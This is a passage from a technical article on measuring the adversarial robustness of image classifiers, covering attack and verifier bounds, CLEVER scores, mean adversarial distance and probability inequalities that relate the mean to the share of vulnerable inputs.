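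Their measurements showed a difference between two CIFAR-10 networks with nearly the same robust accuracy. For perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy was 0% for an ordinary network and 1.4% for one trained on randomly altered images. The average L∞ distance to the adversarial examples was 0.0052 for the ordinary network and 0.0102 for the other, or about 1.3/255 and 2.6/255.

A third network, trained on adversarial examples, was harder to measure. Even after Siedel and colleagues raised the maximum number of steps from 500 to 10,000, neither attack found an adversarial example for 4% of the images. For those images they recorded the largest distance found for any other image. Because a failed search proves nothing about ρ(x), that value is a guess and not an upper bound.

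### Verifiers and the lower bound

To prove that a radius is safe, a verifier has to account for every input in the ball. The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input coordinate, computes the range of each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the scores. If the lowest possible gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score is above zero, no adversarial example exists in the ball.

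The ranges are often too wide. For network B at radius ε, the term −4x can be as low as −4ε, and 3.9·ReLU(x − 0.2) can be as low as 0, so the method guarantees a gap of only 1 − 4ε. It certifies radii up to 0.25, though the true distance is 2.2. These two minimums cannot occur together, because the ReLU is large exactly where x is large, but the method bounds each term separately.

Better verifiers keep track of it by putting straight lines above and below each ReLU. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so B's gap is at least

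1 − 4x + 3.9(x − 0.2) = 0.22 − 0.1x

This is positive for every x below 2.2, so one line certifies every radius below the true distance. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the lines fit less well and the errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove that a safe radius is safe. An *incomplete* verifier stops there, while a *complete* verifier picks a ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. In each case the ReLU is exactly linear and the bounds become tighter. This method, called branch and bound, always gives an answer if it has unlimited time, but every split can double the number of cases.

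A verifier answers one question at a time: is this radius safe? To turn the answers into a distance, Bosman and colleagues use binary search, an idea they trace to Tjeng and colleagues (2019). If a radius is safe, so is every smaller one, and if a ball contains an adversarial example, so does every larger ball. Each answer therefore rules out part of the range. For their MNIST experiments they chose 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, spaced 0.002 apart. Suppose that the verifier proves 0.003 safe and finds an adversarial example at radius 0.005. Then

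0.003 ≤ ρ(x) ≤ 0.005

ρ(x) is therefore between about 0.8 and 1.3 pixel steps. If an attack then finds an adversarial example at distance 0.004, the upper bound falls to 0.004, and the lower bound stays the same until a verifier proves a larger radius.

### What exact search costs

Bosman and colleagues gave the verifier at most an hour to check each radius. Ordinary binary search works badly under these conditions because one slow check delays all the later ones. They used a variant called k-binary search, which checks k radii in parallel. When the search finds that a radius is safe, it cancels the checks on smaller radii, and when it finds an adversarial example within a radius, it cancels the checks on larger ones.

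On twelve small MNIST networks, the search with k = 2 needed an average of 11.78 questions per digit. With only one question at a time it needed 12.68:

| Radii tested at once | Questions per digit | Processor time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.78 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 | 28.51 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |

Testing more radii at once shortened the wait but used more processor time, partly on queries whose results were no longer needed. The linear program of Bastani and colleagues took 1.5 seconds per digit on LeNet, but it gives only an upper bound on the distance. The search took longer but bracketed the distance, and queries that the verifier could not resolve widened the bracket in only 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and digit.

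The larger networks went much less well, even with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and won the annual verification competition in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Here Bosman and colleagues searched in whole pixel steps, so a perfect search would leave a gap of one step. The table gives results for two convolutional networks, the type that researchers normally use for images, with ordinary and with adversarial training:

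| Network | Training | Images with no question answered | Average gap for the rest, in pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 22% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 47% | 11.7 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 0% | 4.1 |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial | 0% | 12.2 |

A gap of 12 steps is wider than the radius of eight steps at which researchers usually compare defences. For such an image, the bracket may not show whether the network is robust at that radius. The undecided radii are mostly those near the true distance, where the verifier has to examine many cases. Robustness is easy to prove at much smaller radii, and an adversarial example is easy to find at much larger ones.

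In the table, adversarial training makes the gap much wider, so the networks whose robustness people most want to confirm are also the hardest to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. AutoAttack failed on 72.41% of the validation images at a radius of 2/255, but α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds for each. These results show only that the network's robust accuracy is at most 72.41%.

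Another way to get tight bounds is to train a network so that it is easy to verify. Melis and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to keep its interval bounds narrow while imitating the first network's predictions. They compared the two at the same radius:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proven robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
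| For verification | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |

The true robust accuracy of the second network lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. This narrow range comes with a loss of more than nine points of accuracy on unaltered images. The loss is larger at the standard radius of 8/255, where the verifiable network labels only 53.69% of unaltered images correctly and has a proven robust accuracy of 35.84%. The first-place network on RobustBench does about twice as well under attack, but nobody has proved a comparable bound for it.

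A seven-layer network is small by current standards. Melis and colleagues also tested their method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and reached a proven robust accuracy of 28.19% at a radius of one pixel step. Bosman and colleagues say that verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. Randomized smoothing works on larger networks, but it certifies a classifier that combines the network's votes on many noisy copies of the input, not the original network.

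### Estimating a bound by sampling

If proofs are out of reach, it may be tempting to estimate the lower bound instead. The best-known attempt is CLEVER, a score from 2018. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derive it as follows. Let g be the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of another class, and let L be the largest size that the gradient of g reaches anywhere within distance R of x, measured in the dual norm. Along a straight line from x, the gap can fall by at most L for every unit of distance. So it stays positive up to a distance of g(x)/L, and

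ρ(x) ≥ min( g(x)/L, R )

when g is the gap to the class that gives the smallest result. This is a theorem, provided that L really is the maximum. Finding the maximum is as hard as the original problem, so CLEVER estimates it. It draws random points from the ball in batches and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits these maxima to a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme value theory that has a definite upper end, and uses that upper end as L.

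For Network A, the score can exceed the true distance, ρ(0) = 0.4. With R = 0.5, the largest slope in range is 4, so the true bound is 1/4 = 0.25, which is below ρ(0). But the slope is 4 only to the right of 0.2. If every sample fell to the left of 0.2, the estimate of L would be 1 and the score would be 0.5. With one input this is unlikely, because the steep part takes up 30% of the interval. In thousands of dimensions, the steep part may occupy so little of the ball that random points almost never land there.

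*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses this weakness to construct a counterexample. Any vulnerable network can be modified to round its inputs up to the nearest of 255 levels. This hardly changes its predictions or its adversarial examples. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at every random sample and CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score. CLEVER's theory does not cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The theory covers those, but the samples still miss them if the ramps are narrow enough.

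The staircase is an example of gradient masking, which hides the gradient information that attacks rely on without moving the decision boundary much. Masking can also happen by accident, for instance when a computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero. Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and that a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

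Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their own network works. A designer who knows about the staircase can compute gradients as if the input had not been rounded. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 photographs. Against the class the network ranked second, the average L2 CLEVER score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after reducing each colour value from eight bits to three, and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so the masking no longer raised the score. All three were below 0.206, the average distance that an attack found for the plain network.

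The reply deals with masks that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already granted that users could work around those. It does not help with unknown steep regions, which turn out to be common. Siedel and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with attack distances for 500 CIFAR-10 images. A score higher than the attack distance cannot be a valid lower bound. In L2, with about half a million samples per image, the score was too high for 14% to 17% of the images, depending on the network. With only 25 samples, it was too high for more than a third.

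CLEVER did worst on the network trained on randomly altered images. In L∞, 54% of its scores were too high, and its average score of 0.0128 was above the average attack distance of 0.0102. Siedel and colleagues suggest that training with random noise made the network smooth at the kind of random points CLEVER samples, but left adversarial examples close by in other directions. The true error rates could be higher but not lower, because the attack distances are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

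*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) adds sampling to a verifier. The method runs random inputs from the ball through the network and uses the range of values observed at each unit, which is narrower than the range a verifier can prove. This raised the certified radius by up to 3.62 times compared with ordinary verifiers, at a stated confidence of at least 99%.

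The basic guarantee behind such a range limits what fraction of the ball can produce values outside it. If 4,603 random inputs never push a unit above some value, then with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the ball does. But adversarial examples could easily fit in that 0.1%, since even strong random noise rarely finds them. To address this gap, Marzari and colleagues draw on extreme value theory, as CLEVER does, and add theorems that limit, with high probability, how far the true extremes can lie beyond the sampled ones. They present the method as a complement to formal proof, for cases where ordinary verifiers reach no conclusion.

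## How does averaging over data turn the distances into one number?

A classifier has a value of ρ at every input, so comparing two classifiers requires a summary of those values. Researchers usually use the expected robustness, E[ρ], which is the mean of ρ over the inputs that a classifier is likely to receive. The smallest value would be the most cautious summary, but for image classifiers it is zero unless the classifier gives every input the same label.

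### Why the worst case is useless

Repeated halving gives a short proof of Izza and Marques-Silva's result that no non-constant classifier is robust everywhere. If a classifier labels two pictures a and b differently, the picture halfway between them must have a different label from at least one of them, so one half of the line from a to b also has differently labelled ends. Repeating this argument k times gives two differently labelled pictures that are ‖a − b‖/2ᵏ apart, so ρ is at most that distance at both of them.

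Any two pictures in the pixel cube are at most 1 apart in L∞, so ten halvings of the segment produce a picture with ρ below 0.001, about a quarter of a pixel step. If the halving continues forever, the segments shrink to a single point, where ρ is exactly zero because ρ is continuous.

This proof requires the line segment from a to b to stay inside the input space, as it does in a cube. The result also holds in any connected space, meaning one that does not split into separate pieces. If ρ were above zero everywhere, every input would have a ball around it with a single label. The regions with different labels would then never touch, so the space would not be connected.

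Strings of bits do not form a connected space, because two different strings differ by at least one bit. But if we flip one bit at a time to get from a string with one label to a string with another, some flip must change the label, so every non-constant classifier has a string with ρ = 1. The worst case is now 1 instead of 0, but it still cannot distinguish one non-constant classifier from another.

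The halving procedure mostly passes through blends of two photographs, which few people would ask a classifier to label. It is more useful to take the minimum distance over the training data alone. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, point out that this is the traditional margin of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. This minimum can differ between classifiers, but it depends on a single input, and adding data can lower it but never raise it.

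Which boundary is better can also depend on whether we use the minimum or the mean distance. On the five points that Izza and Marques-Silva used, the fitted boundary at 0.6946 has a minimum distance of 0.005 and a mean distance of 0.339. Moving the boundary to 0.55 raises the minimum to 0.15 but lowers the mean to 0.31.

### Definition and estimate

For a classifier f and a distribution D of inputs, the definition that Fawzi and colleagues gave is

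E[ρ] = the mean of ρ(x) when x is drawn from D

The average distance depends on the input distribution as well as the classifier, so it can change when the distribution does, even if the decision boundary stays the same. Because ρ is infinite for a constant classifier, *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines the mean only for non-constant ones. Diochnos and colleagues define a mean for each of the three meanings of "adversarial example", and Liu still gives all three in 2026.

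Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the measure with tiny square pictures that each contain one vertical or horizontal line. They add a small number a to every pixel of the vertical pictures and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels then labels every picture correctly. With four pixels and a = 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.05 moves any picture to the boundary. The L2 distance to the boundary is 0.1 for every picture, so the mean is also 0.1.

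A quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction is just as accurate, but fooling it requires a change that visibly alters the direction. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that when classifiers have similar accuracy, a larger mean distance indicates that the classifier has learned a stronger concept.

Nobody knows the distribution of real photographs, so researchers average over N test inputs:

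(ρ(x₁) + … + ρ(x_N)) / N

If the inputs are independent draws from D and the distances are exact, this estimate is unbiased. Its typical error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of ρ, so using four times as many inputs halves the error.

### The mean is an area

The mean also has a geometric interpretation. Imagine increasing a radius t from zero and counting an input as a survivor for as long as ρ(x) is greater than t. Each input survives over a stretch of length ρ(x), so

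ρ(x) = ∫₀^∞ 1[ρ(x) > t] dt

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over the data turns the indicator into a probability. Swapping the average and the integral is valid because nothing in the integral is negative. The result is

E[ρ] = ∫₀^∞ P(ρ > t) dt

The mean is therefore the area under the survival curve, which plots the share of inputs with ρ above t against t. Classifier B from the first section has distances of 3, 5, 20, 20 and 20 pixel steps. Its curve is at 100% up to 3, 80% from 3 to 5, and 60% from 5 to 20. The area is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.6 = 13.6, which is the average of the five distances. Classifier A's distances are all 9, so its area is 9.

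If every misclassified input counts as having distance zero, the inputs with distance greater than t are those that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to t. The height of the curve at t is therefore the robust accuracy at that radius. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls from there, and the area under it is the mean distance. Inputs at a distance of exactly t could make the curve differ from the robust accuracy at individual radii, but this doesn't change the area.

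Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the height of this curve at one point. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one radius.

A single point on the curve gives a lower bound on the mean distance. Every input that is robust at ε has a distance of at least ε, so the mean is at least ε times the robust accuracy at ε. If the first-place network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of exactly 73.71% at ε = 8 pixel steps, its mean distance would be at least 5.9 pixel steps. The same point gives no upper bound, because the robust inputs could be at distance 9 or at distance 90.

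Scionis and colleagues rank defences by this area, divided by the area for a hypothetical best defence. For each image, that defence has the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieved. All the curves reach zero within the range they use, so the score is a ratio of two mean distances. Of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks, one by Cui and colleagues had the highest robust accuracy at 8/255 in L∞, 67.9%. A network by Gowal and colleagues had 66.7% but ranked first by area, with a mean distance about 5% larger. That advantage must come from other radii. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger against small perturbations or large ones.

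### Two classes on a line

We can calculate the mean exactly in an example with a known distribution. Suppose the inputs are numbers from two equally likely classes, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, one with mean −2 and the other with mean 2. The classifier puts its boundary at 0, so ρ(x) = |x|.

The two classes are mirror images, so |x| has the same distribution in both. Statisticians call it a *folded* normal distribution, because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the curve over onto the positive half. *On the folded normal distribution* (2014) gives its density as the sum of two normal curves, here centred at 2 and −2 and restricted to positive values. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *Adversarial Sign-Corrupted Isotonic Regression* (2022) gives the mean of the folded version as

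σ√(2/π) · exp(−μ²/2σ²) + μ(1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the first term is 0.108 and the second is 1.909, so E[ρ] is about 2.017.

The survival curve starts at 100% and falls slowly to 84% at a distance of 1. It is steepest around 2, where half the inputs survive. About 16% survive at 3 and 2% at 4. The area under the curve is 2.017.

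The mean is slightly above 2 because about 2.3% of the inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier already mislabels these inputs, but the calculation still includes their distances to the boundary as positive numbers.

### Which inputs count, and for how much

Researchers disagree about what to do with those 2.3%, and about what to average. The choice changes the result even in this simple example:

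| Convention | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean over all inputs | 2.017 |
| Mean with errors counted as zero | 2.008 |
| Mean over correctly classified inputs only | 2.055 |
| Median over all inputs | 2.000 |
| Mean of distance divided by input size | 1 |

Fawzi and colleagues average the distance to the boundary over all inputs, as do Etmann and colleagues. This makes sense for studying the boundary, and it works without labels. But it also means that misclassified inputs far from the boundary raise the average. Fawzi and colleagues note that Szegedy and colleagues instead averaged the smallest perturbations that cause a misclassification, which are zero for inputs that are already misclassified. This second average can never be larger than the first.

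In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues use another convention, defining the *average minimum distortion* as the mean distance over correctly classified inputs only. Multiplying this mean by the accuracy gives the mean with errors counted as zero. The two are close in the example, where the accuracy is 97.7%, but for the previous section's verifiable CIFAR-10 network, with 53.69% accuracy, the mean with errors counted as zero would be little more than half the other.

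With accuracies like that, the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one network is 90% accurate with a mean distance of 6 steps over its correct inputs, and another is 60% accurate with a mean of 8. The less accurate network ranks higher if errors are left out, but lower if they count as zero, because its mean is then 4.8 steps and the other's is 5.4. Leaving out errors also means averaging the two networks over different pictures, with more of the difficult ones excluded for the less accurate network. Counting errors as zero is the fairer way to compare networks.

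Some researchers divide each distance by the norm of the input before averaging. This makes the result the same whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. But the same L2 distance of 0.5 then becomes 5% for a dark picture of norm 10 and 1.25% for a bright picture of norm 40. For a linear classifier with two classes and a boundary through the origin, Etmann and colleagues show that ρ(x) = ‖x‖·|cos δ|, where δ is the angle between the input and the weights. Dividing by ‖x‖ leaves only |cos δ|. On a line, cos δ is always 1 or −1, so the last row of the table is 1 whatever the data.

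Etmann and colleagues reported medians in their experiments because a few inputs had extreme distances, especially with a simple attack that searches along a single gradient direction. One huge value can raise a mean a lot but hardly moves a median. The median also leaves out almost everything else about the distances. Classifier B's median would still be 20 if its distances of 3 and 5 both fell to zero.

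Bastani and colleagues averaged only the distances up to a cutoff, a statistic they called adversarial severity. With a cutoff of 8 steps, classifier B scores 4, the mean of 3 and 5. If B improved so that the distance of 5 became 9, that input would drop out of the average and the score would fall to 3. Because adversarial severity can get worse when a classifier improves, it should be reported with the adversarial frequency.

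*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) averages the reciprocals of the distances instead, for classifiers that first describe an input by a list of concepts and then choose a label from that list. An input at distance ρ in the space of concepts has an "attackability" of 1/(ρ + 10⁻⁸), so a shorter distance gives a higher value. For the pixel distances of the two small classifiers, the mean attackability is 0.111 for A and 0.137 for B. A is therefore safer by this measure, although B has the larger mean distance, 13.6 against 9. The reciprocal gives the inputs with the shortest distances so much weight that, in the example with two normal distributions, its mean would be infinite without the added 10⁻⁸. The paper also reports the median, the 95th percentile and the interquartile range.

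### Averaging bounds

All these conventions assume that the distances are known. For real networks, researchers average the results of attacks or verifiers instead, and averaging does not cancel out the errors in those results.

Attack distances are upper bounds, so their mean is at least as large as the mean of the true distances over the same inputs. When Siedel and colleagues reduced the step size of their attack, the average distance over 20 images fell, even though the network and images were the same. Testing more images does not remove this bias. In the example with two normal distributions, the standard deviation of ρ is 0.97, so 1,000 inputs give a typical sampling error of 0.03 in the mean. An attack that overestimates every distance by 10% would raise the mean by 0.2.

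This one-sided error also affects comparisons. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network, and rejecting it if its curve is already below that of an established defence tested with 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. This saves computing time, but the established defence's distances are also upper bounds. A stronger attack could lower its curve below the new defence's, so we cannot tell from the early result which network is more robust.

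Certified radii have the opposite bias. Each is at most ρ(x), so their mean is too low unless every certificate is exact. *MACER* (2020), which describes a method of training for large certified radii, reports both the average and several points on the curve. For one classifier of house-number photographs, the certified accuracy was 86% at radius 0, then 72%, 56% and 39% at L2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and zero at 1. Because the curve never rises, these points alone put the area under it between 0.42 and 0.63, a range that contains the reported average certified radius of 0.540.

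If every input has both an attack distance and a certificate, the true mean distance over those inputs lies between the two means. Both must use the same classifier, the same norm and the same treatment of errors. Each certificate must also be a valid lower bound, and comparing the means may not reveal the ones that aren't. For Siedel and colleagues' ordinary network in L2, the mean CLEVER score was 0.090, below the mean attack distance of 0.146, even though some individual scores were too high to be valid lower bounds.

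Failed searches cause a different problem, because leaving them out can make the mean too low. Suppose that five inputs have distances of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and that an attack searches only up to 10. It finds the first four distances exactly and fails on the last input. Dropping the failure gives a mean of 5, when the true mean is 10. A stronger attack that also succeeded on the last input would raise the reported mean, so the network would look more robust because the attack had improved. If the attack also overestimates the distances it does find, that error raises the mean while the dropped failures lower it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true mean.

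Siedel and colleagues' substitute values keep failed searches from lowering the mean, but they are still guesses. A safer choice is to fix a maximum distance T and average the smaller of ρ(x) and T. This average is the area under the survival curve from 0 to T. A failed search can then count as T, which is a valid upper bound whether or not a closer adversarial example exists. In the example with five inputs and T = 10, the mean is 6, and a stronger attack cannot raise it.

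### From 2015 to 2024

Fawzi and colleagues introduced the mean in order to prove upper bounds on it, and much of the early work on it was theoretical. In 2024, Siedel and colleagues adopted the same formula under the name *mean adversarial distance* and argued for it as a practical measurement. They observed that papers rarely report it and that most evaluations of defences omit it. They also changed what it measures. The formula they quote covers every change of prediction, but their results assign distance zero to images that are misclassified from the start.

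Their averages for three CIFAR-10 networks, over 500 images, were:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 0.146 | 0.0052 |
| On randomly altered images | 7.67 | 0.305 | 0.0102 |
| On adversarial examples | not reported | 1.78 | not reported |

Training on randomly altered images roughly doubled the mean distance in all three norms but hardly changed robust accuracy at 8/255. The mean is most useful in cases like this, where the usual radius is so large that nearly every input fails and the accuracies can hardly differ. Adversarial training raised the mean L2 distance to twelve times that of the ordinary network, though this figure includes the guessed distances.

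Siedel and colleagues write that the full set of distances provides more detail than the mean. Kielhöfer and colleagues object that when the distances vary widely or include outliers, the mean may not reflect how robust the network is on an individual input.

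## Why can expected robustness be high while adversarial examples lie close by?

The average distance to the decision boundary can be high because a few inputs are very far from it, even if most inputs are almost on it. A simple example is an extreme case of the objection by Kielhöfer and colleagues.

### A high mean from one input in ten

Suppose that the inputs are numbers. Nine in ten equal 0.01 and belong to class 1, and the rest equal −20 and belong to class 0. A classifier with its boundary at 0 labels all of them correctly, and its expected robustness is

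0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.009

In this example, 90% of the inputs are within 0.01 of the boundary, but the mean is 2.009 because the distant 10% contribute 2 of that total. The two normal distributions in the previous section had almost the same mean, 2.017, but only about 0.1% of their inputs were within 0.01 of the boundary.

Other means and other shares work just as well. To put a share p of the inputs at a tiny distance δ and still have a mean of m, place the remaining inputs at a distance of

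(m − pδ) / (1 − p)

If 99% of inputs are 0.001 away from their nearest adversarial example, the mean distance can still be 5 if the other 1% are about 500 away. The vulnerable share can be anything below 100% if the input space is large enough.

The data do not force these small distances on the classifier, because the two classes are 20.01 apart. Other boundaries also label every input correctly:

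| Boundary | Distance for 90% of inputs | Distance for 10% of inputs | Mean | Mean with distances capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 20 | 2.009 | 0.109 |
| −9.995 | 10.005 | 10.005 | 10.005 | 1 |
| −19.99 | 20 | 0.01 | 18.001 | 0.901 |

The boundary in the middle is more than 10 away from every input, but the mean distance is highest for the last boundary, which is only 0.01 away from a tenth of the inputs. Moving the boundary one unit to the left adds 1 to the distance of 90% of the inputs and subtracts 1 from the distance of the other 10%, so the mean rises by 0.8. When one class is more common, the mean is therefore highest for a boundary right next to the rarer class. If both classes were equally common, the gains and losses would cancel, and every boundary in the gap would have the same mean.

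The same effect explains why the boundary close to class 1 had the higher mean on Izza and Marques-Silva's five points, since three of those points are in class 0 and two are in class 1.

In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in the plane, where the mean is higher for the straight boundary with the smaller margin. They also call the mean statistically weak, because it depends on which inputs happen to be in the test set. With the boundary at 0, a test set of ten random inputs has a 35% chance of containing none from the distant group, and the estimated mean is then 0.01 instead of 2.009. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error falls to 0.06. But even a perfect estimate of the mean doesn't show that 90% of the inputs are next to the boundary.

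The high means come from distances far larger than is useful. If we cap every distance at 1, as in the last column of the table, the middle boundary ranks first. This cap follows the same principle as the cutoff that Bastani and colleagues used.

They consider adversarial frequency usually more important than adversarial severity. With a cutoff of 1, the boundaries at 0 and −19.99 both have a severity of 0.01, but the frequency is 90% for the boundary at 0 and 10% for the one at −19.99.

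### A low mean is proof of vulnerability

Distances cannot be negative, so a low mean leaves little room for large ones. Markov's inequality makes this precise. For any t above 0,

P(ρ ≥ t) ≤ E[ρ] / t

Rearranging the previous section's lower bound on the mean gives an upper limit on the share of inputs with large distances. If the mean is 0.01, at most 10% of inputs have a distance of 0.1 or more.

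Researchers can use this inequality without knowing the exact distances, because the mean attack distance is never below the true mean. For Siedel and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the mean L∞ attack distance is 0.0052. Dividing this by 8/255 (about 0.031) gives 0.166, so at most 17% of the images can have a distance of 8/255 or more. For the network trained on randomly altered images, the mean is 0.0102 and the limit is 33%.

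The measured robust accuracies at this radius were much lower, at 0% and 1.4%. Markov's inequality is so loose here because it allows all the other images to have a distance of zero.

A high mean alone does not limit the share of vulnerable inputs, because the two-group construction can put almost all the inputs next to the boundary for any mean.

### What a maximum or a standard deviation adds

Suppose that no input has a distance above M. Then M − ρ is never negative, and applying Markov's inequality to it gives, for any t below M,

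P(ρ ≤ t) ≤ (M − E[ρ]) / (M − t)

This is the reverse Markov inequality. For pictures, ρ has a natural maximum of this kind. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 turns any picture into uniform mid-grey, so in L∞, ρ is at most 0.5 for every picture that the classifier labels differently from the grey one.

If M = 0.5 for all inputs and the mean distance is 0.1, which is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255, the inequality still allows 85% of the inputs to have a distance of 8/255 or less. No tighter bound is possible without more information, because a classifier with 85.4% of its inputs at exactly 8/255 and the rest at 0.5 has a mean distance of 0.1. To guarantee that no more than 10% of the inputs are within 8/255, the mean distance would have to be at least 0.453, close to the maximum of 0.5.

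This inequality gives a loose bound for the house-number classifier from *MACER*. The classifier's certified radii were all below 1 and averaged 0.540, so at most 61% of them could be 0.25 or less. The actual share was 28%, since certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 72%.

Capping the distances at some T gives them a maximum for any classifier. With a cap of 1, the boundary at 0 has a capped mean of 0.109, so at most (1 − 0.109)/(1 − 0.01) = 90% of inputs can be within 0.01 of it, which is exactly the true share.

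The standard deviation s also helps. Cantelli's inequality says that for any t below the mean,

P(ρ ≤ t) ≤ s² / (s² + (E[ρ] − t)²)

It too follows from Markov's inequality:

- Write a for E[ρ] − t, and choose any u of at least 0. Every input with ρ ≤ t has E[ρ] − ρ + u ≥ a + u, so the square of the left-hand side is at least (a + u)².
- The mean of that square over all inputs is s² + u², so Markov's inequality limits the share of such inputs to (s² + u²)/(a + u)².
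- The limit is lowest when u = s²/a, where it equals s²/(s² + a²).

For the two normal distributions, the standard deviation s is 0.97, and Cantelli's inequality allows at most 29% of the inputs to be within 0.5 of the boundary. The true share is 6.1%. For the two-group example, s is about 6.0, and the limit on the share within 0.01 is 90%, which is exactly the true share. The mean distances in the two examples are almost the same, but in the two-group example the standard deviation is three times the mean, so some distances must be far from it.

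Calculating the standard deviation s requires no extra attacks, because it uses the same distances as the mean, but s is less reliable when those distances are only bounds. Overestimated distances can have a larger or smaller spread than the true ones, so Cantelli's inequality guarantees nothing when s comes from an attack. Markov's inequality remains valid with a mean attack distance, and the reverse version with a mean certified radius, because in both cases the error in the mean can only loosen the limit.

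### The attacker chooses the input

Expected robustness weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker can look for a weak one. In the example with two normal distributions, the probability that a random input is within 0.5 of the boundary is

Φ(−1.5) − Φ(−2.5) = 0.0668 − 0.0062 = 0.0606

An attacker with k independent inputs has at least one this close with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0606)ᵏ, which is 46% for ten inputs and about 96% for 50. Inputs within 0.01 of the boundary are much rarer, but an attacker with about 2,800 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding one.

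This calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Choosing among fifty almost identical photographs of one face makes little difference to pointwise robustness, because it cannot differ between two inputs by more than the distance between them.

Real attackers usually cannot calculate these distances, but they may not need to. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who can only submit inputs to a network and read its scores. The easiest tenth of images took a small fraction of the average number of attempts, and attackers could largely predict in advance which images would be easy. The study measured effort rather than distance, but the average is misleading for the same reason, since an attacker who can choose among images can target the easy ones.

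In some applications, the attacker cares about only one class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of malware detection, where the defender may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Suppose that class 0 in the two-group example is malware. The boundary at −19.99 has the highest mean of the three, 18.001 over all programs, but every malicious program is 0.01 away from being accepted, so the mean over malware alone is 0.01.

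An attacker may also use inputs that are not in the data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that attackers in most scenarios do not have to supply naturally occurring inputs. The distribution D gives inputs outside the data no weight, so they have no effect on E[ρ]. In the two-group example, an input of 0.0001 is only 0.0001 from the boundary at 0, but it never occurs in the data, so it does not affect the mean of 2.009. A classifier could have high mean robustness on photographs and still change its label after tiny changes to drawings or deliberately strange images.

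### Random changes to one input

Robustness can also be averaged over perturbations of a single input. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines the average-case robustness at x as the probability that the classifier keeps its label when random noise changes x. Most of these random perturbations are not aimed at the boundary, whereas E[ρ] averages over inputs and uses the most damaging perturbation of each one.

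Gaussian noise adds an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. That component is normal with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions, so the label flips with probability exactly Φ(−ρ(x)/σ), where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the boundary. But the total length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions n and is close to σ√n.

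A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 in each dimension has a length of about 14. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance 1 from the image, this noise flips the label with probability only Φ(−4), or about 3 times in 100,000. A step of length just over 1 straight toward the boundary always flips it.

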